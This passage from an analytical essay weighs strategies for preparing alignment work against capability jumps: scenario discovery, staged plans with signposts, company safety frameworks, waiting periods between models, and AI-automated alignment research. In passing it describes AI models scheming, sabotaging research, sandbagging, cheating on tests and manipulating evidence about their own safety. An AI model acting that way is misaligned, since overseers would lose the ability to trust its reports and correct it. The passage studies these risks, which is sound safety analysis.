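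A story can reveal a problem that a simulation leaves out. Suppose a company's spring tests find a flaw that near-term methods can repair in six weeks, but a rival is only four weeks behind. The company would be tempted to skip the repair. Simulating more futures would not reveal this temptation, because none of the funder's four quantities covers it.

But a single story describes only one future, and it has no coverage or density. The AI Futures Project warns that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that also work in other plausible worlds. It says a good proposal must have at least one plausible success story, whereas scenario discovery looks for the conditions behind many failures.

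In role-play exercises, players make the decisions that a writer or programmer would otherwise have to invent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a robot insurgency. By Girven's count, RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. These sessions can show that officials misunderstand each other or don't know who is in charge, but they can't cover many combinations of conditions. Four quantities with three levels each make 81 combinations, and running one session of each wouldn't show whether different players would have decided differently.

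### Whether the search only repeats the modeller's assumptions

The main weakness of scenario discovery for alignment is that nobody has a validated model linking research effort to success. People can check a water model against decades of records on rainfall and water use, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes practical risk modelling for AI as "fragmented".

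In the invented case, the formula multiplies the size of the jump by the share of a method's effect that is lost, so nearly all the failures had to be in futures with large jumps and low transfer. This was clear from the equation without running 1,000 simulations. Another modeller might assume that researchers will replace every method after a jump, so the speed of replacement matters instead. The search would then probably find "large jump and long lead time", and the funder would spend money on faster research instead of better transfer.

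The ranges are assumptions too. If the range allows jumps of up to five years, the main formula alone produces failures in about 17% of futures. This rises to about 42% if it allows jumps of up to ten years, with the same programme and equation. The share of futures that fail is therefore not the probability of failure. In the discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a reader objected that the choice of worst cases could be arbitrary. The author agreed, but thought that methods for selecting scenarios, together with some judgement, could handle the problem better than guesswork.

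RAND's analysts had a similar argument in 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged colleagues to predict the war with the combat simulations they had built. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

A simulation can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, even when it can't predict whether they will hold. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, which two government agencies had estimated would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of simulation runs and found that two mattered most: how likely a very large attack was, and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners afterwards. The agencies had made the doubtful assumption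 that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that with almost any other assumption, the agencies would have found that the insurance saved taxpayers money.

This is a good defence of using scenario discovery to examine an argument. Anyone who says near-term work will be enough has to write down how much of an alignment method's effect survives a jump in capability, and a critic can then dispute that number. It is a weaker defence of using the results to divide a budget, because exposing an assumption doesn't make it correct. A figure such as "83% density" can also look like a measurement when it follows from the equation.

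Modellers could reduce the problem by running the search with several rival equations and rejecting any that contradict existing experiments, such as the games that tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. If low transfer was still a condition for failure under most of the remaining equations, a funder would have a decent reason to pay for better measurements of transfer. The equations could still all be wrong about superintelligence in the same way, since none of the experiments included a superintelligent system.

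## Preparing in stages as capabilities grow

Once planners know which conditions would make a plan fail, they can watch for them and change the plan when they appear. Planners call this an *adaptive pathway*, a series of possible actions with signposts that show when to take each one. An alignment programme that worked this way would aim at the next capability level, look for signs that a harder one was coming, and then raise its target. This seems to avoid the choice between the likeliest level and the hardest plausible one.

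### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

England's Environment Agency uses an adaptive pathway to protect London and the Thames Estuary from tidal floods. According to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the agency based its plan on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Building for 2.7 metres straight away would mean paying for defences that London may never need. The agency instead monitors ten indicators of change and strengthens the defences in stages.

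*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the plan, describes how the stages fit together. Each new defence has a lead time, so the agency has to decide on it in advance, with a margin for uncertainty. If the indicators differ significantly from what the plan assumed, the agency has to review it.

The biggest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. The agency needs an upgraded barrier or a replacement in operation by 2070. It originally favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. A later review found that the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency is keeping them all open.

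The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a review every five years and an update every ten. The first full update changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists:

| | Original plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | by 2050 | by 2040 |
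| Time needed to plan the downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The downstream upgrades are still due by 2040. A planner who trusted the old five-year figure might have started planning in 2035 and finished the plans between 2045 and 2050, with construction still to begin.

Sea level is much easier to plan around than AI. Even a rise of 2.7 metres, spread evenly over ninety years, adds only 15 centimetres between reviews, while AI capability may rise much further between tests. Measuring the tide also doesn't change how it behaves, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

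### Warning time and lead time

A staged plan works only if people notice warning signs early enough to develop each alignment method before they need it.

months late = lead time − warning time

If a method takes 12 months to prepare and the signpost gives 6 months' warning, work has to begin at least 6 months before the signpost appears. Nobody knows that date in advance, so planners can't use the signpost to decide when to start. They can choose an earlier signpost, but earlier ones usually produce more false alarms.

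Faster progress shortens the warning more than one might expect. Suppose a company puts its signpost 12 months of ordinary progress below a dangerous capability level. It tests its models every three months and takes a month to analyse the results, so it may notice the sign four months late. The method it needs takes six months to prepare. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Pace of progress | From signpost to dangerous level | Warning left | Method ready |
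|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 months | 8 months | 2 months early |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months late |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | none | 6 months late |

Doubling the pace removes three-quarters of the warning, because the four-month delay stays the same. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace has already doubled. Even if AI also halved the time needed to prepare the method, from six months to three, the method would be ready a month late.

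If a capability jump takes a model past both the signpost and the dangerous level between two tests, the signpost gives the company no advance warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Some jumps might still come with other warnings. For example, a company might see AI taking over more and more of its research before any single model did surprisingly well on a test.

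The running example gives a rough idea of how often such warnings would have to come. Suppose a staged programme does near-term work and switches entirely to superintelligence when it sees a sign. After a jump, it does as well as the hard-target programme (45) if the warning was long enough and only as well as the near-term programme (20) otherwise. Let q be the share of jumps that come with enough warning. If the chance of a jump is 0.3, the staged programme's expected value is

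0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × (20 + 25q) = 72.5 + 7.5q

The split programme scores 75.5, so staging is better only if more than 40% of jumps come with enough warning. False alarms raise that threshold to 59% if the staged programme switches needlessly in a fifth of gradual worlds and then does only as well in those worlds as the hard-target programme.

A company can restrict access to a model within hours, but a new safeguard can take months even if engineers already know roughly how to build it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It had a technical approach in mind and moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic finished on 6 October, nearly three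 months ahead of its target but seven and a half months after setting the goal.

Developing mathematical theory, building new institutions and training researchers take much longer. Security against hostile states may too, since Anthropic expects to need "moonshot" research projects for it. A staged plan has to start this work before any sign appears, so it will include part of the hard-target programme from the beginning.

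### Capability thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies already have staged plans, which they call frontier safety frameworks. Each names capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs when it reaches them.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Under such a commitment, if safeguards take a long time to develop, the company delays the product until they are ready.

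Anthropic changed this approach in February 2026. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the latter alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but without an unconditional pause, safeguards can again arrive too late.

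The current version has four thresholds:

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic thinks a developer should argue convincingly |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | The same for well-resourced groups |
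| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position, such as inside an AI company | AI won't do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, starting with AI | Models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and neither states nor company insiders can misuse them to cause one |

The threshold for AI research is the most relevant one to a jump in capabilities. Anthropic will treat it as met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat it as met if the pace of progress doubles, AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent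 to having 81 times as much.

METR's October estimate puts Anthropic close to that doubling. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy. A doubled pace is a rather late sign, though, because it has already shortened the warning time by the time anyone measures it. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It also warns that AI may by then be producing much of the evidence about its own safety, and could manipulate that evidence.

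The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, addressed the gap between tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. It would set its warning level far enough below each "critical capability level" that a model shouldn't pass the critical level before the next test. This protects against any jump in capability smaller than the margin between the two levels.

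The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its plan, much like Anthropic's, depends on what competitors do.

### A waiting period between models

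Another way to meet the lead-time condition is to slow the rise in capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November, he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

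*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full a proposal for a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that period, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

Sixty to ninety days would probably be enough to run existing tests on a new model, restrict what it can do and repair some simple faults. But Anthropic needed seven and a half months for its red-teaming project, and research on a new alignment method could take years. Some faults may not show up in time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a similar rule that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The delay would grow because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such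 as those that involve memory, long tasks or many agents working together. The post also mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which would allow only models at least nine months old to assist AI research, a delay long enough to have covered the red-teaming project.

The waits would add up over several models, but the estimated total delay is only a few months. Lifland estimates that if the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to get the result in their title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is short because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which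 is only slightly less capable. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain and come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement with Gould and Bostock's result is weak evidence. Gould and Bostock contrast their result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour but needs to stop. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland considers the commitment small but not negligible, and useful practice for longer waits.

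Amodei's rule would restrict only capabilities research, so safety researchers could study the stronger model, and perhaps use it, before it sped up development of the next one. That would be an advantage over a simple delay. But because the wait begins after training ends, it would slow a feedback loop that runs through several models and do little about a jump in capability within a single training run. After such a jump, the new model may already be dangerous to test.

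### Having AI do the later research

Planners could also try to shorten the lead time. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to align an AI that could do research at a roughly human level, then have it work on the harder capability levels. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this plan in an essay on automating alignment research. Following Leike, he calls such a system an *alignment MVP* (for "minimum viable product"), meaning one that would safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

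Carlsmith thinks building an alignment MVP is a better goal than trying to align a superintelligence with human labour alone. The MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided.

The speed-up would have to be large. If aligning a superintelligence would take human researchers twenty years, AI researchers working ten times as fast would need two. If AI beats all humans at the job within a year of full automation, as Greenblatt expects, the alignment work would finish at least a year too late unless companies slowed down. Carlsmith also considers restraint on capabilities extremely important, even if automation goes well.

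The plan can fail in several other ways. Research at the level of top human experts may not be enough to solve the problem. Companies may devote too little computing power to the work, or find too few examples of good alignment research to train the AI on. The AI might also be scheming, in which case it could sabotage its research or hide how capable it is.

Carlsmith emphasizes the difficulty of evaluating the research, which could make the plan fail even if the AI isn't scheming. An AI might learn to cheat on the checks, for example by getting around a software test, or it might produce work that nobody knows how to judge. People who review a human colleague's work usually have some reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI was trying to, so they need to check its work more carefully.

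Much of the work is feasible to check, because other people can repeat an experiment and a computer can verify a formal proof. But Carlsmith expects trouble with what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people can judge a claim only by thinking about it. An example might be an argument about what a superintelligence would want once it no longer needed people. Human researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

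Even a modest rate of undetected mistakes could make an alignment plan much less likely to work. Suppose AI produces 1,000 results, 50 of them flawed, and reviewers catch half of the flawed ones and accept all the good ones. About 2.6% of the accepted results are then wrong. If an alignment plan needs twenty of these results to be right, and the flaws are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all twenty are. If reviewers caught 90% of the flawed results, that chance would rise to about 90%.

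Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first and using it to improve how everything else is evaluated, for example by developing better methods for detecting scheming. The evidence so far fits this order fairly well. Chen and colleagues' AI agents beat human researchers at repairing alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. Epoch AI's more open-ended test revealed the kind of cheating that evaluation has to catch.

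Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies will face similar problems when they automate other sciences, and will have strong commercial reasons to solve them. Critics reply that capabilities research has an easier final test. A developer whose new model isn't actually better will eventually see this in its revenue and can try again, whereas an alignment mistake could stay hidden until it was irreversible. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

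Omissions are harder to check than errors. A human expert can usually judge whether an AI is right that a research plan lacks an important idea, but has no comparable way to confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith responds that, without scheming, this problem looks much the same as in capabilities research, where an AI may also fail to suggest something useful. This is a good reply about the problem's difficulty but not about its consequences, because a company that overlooks a better training method loses some efficiency, while one that overlooks a flaw in its alignment plan could lose control of its AI.

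A more basic objection is that AI might be able to seize power before it can do expert alignment research. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, but expects that an AI capable of taking over would usually be capable of the research too.

Unfinished human research could still guide automated researchers, as Nesov argued. One reader objected that these automated researchers would pursue only the ideas that AI company leaders respected, because the companies control most of the computing power. Another reader thought outsiders could use commercially available models. That answer is less convincing now that the companies reportedly have far more powerful unreleased models.

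### Why starting with near-term work keeps options open

Ord's reason for preparing for early scenarios first also applies to capability levels, because a team can move from near-term to long-term work more easily than the reverse. This is a good argument for near-term work if the harder level comes later, but a team that follows it will be unprepared if the next model jumps straight to that level.

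The argument also fails for work that people have to do in sequence. Sixty engineers might inspect code in one year that would take one engineer sixty years. But suppose governments want a treaty on AI training, and need two years to negotiate its terms, then two to develop equipment that can verify compliance, and two more to install it and train inspectors. Extra staff wouldn't help much, because each step depends on the one before. To have the treaty in force by the start of 2034, governments would have to begin by the start of 2028, even if every model they had tested by then was safe.

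Building a research field is similar, because its first students have to become experts before they can train many others. A funder could therefore pay for a small theory group and several doctoral students now, and delay most large engineering projects until there was a sign that they were needed.
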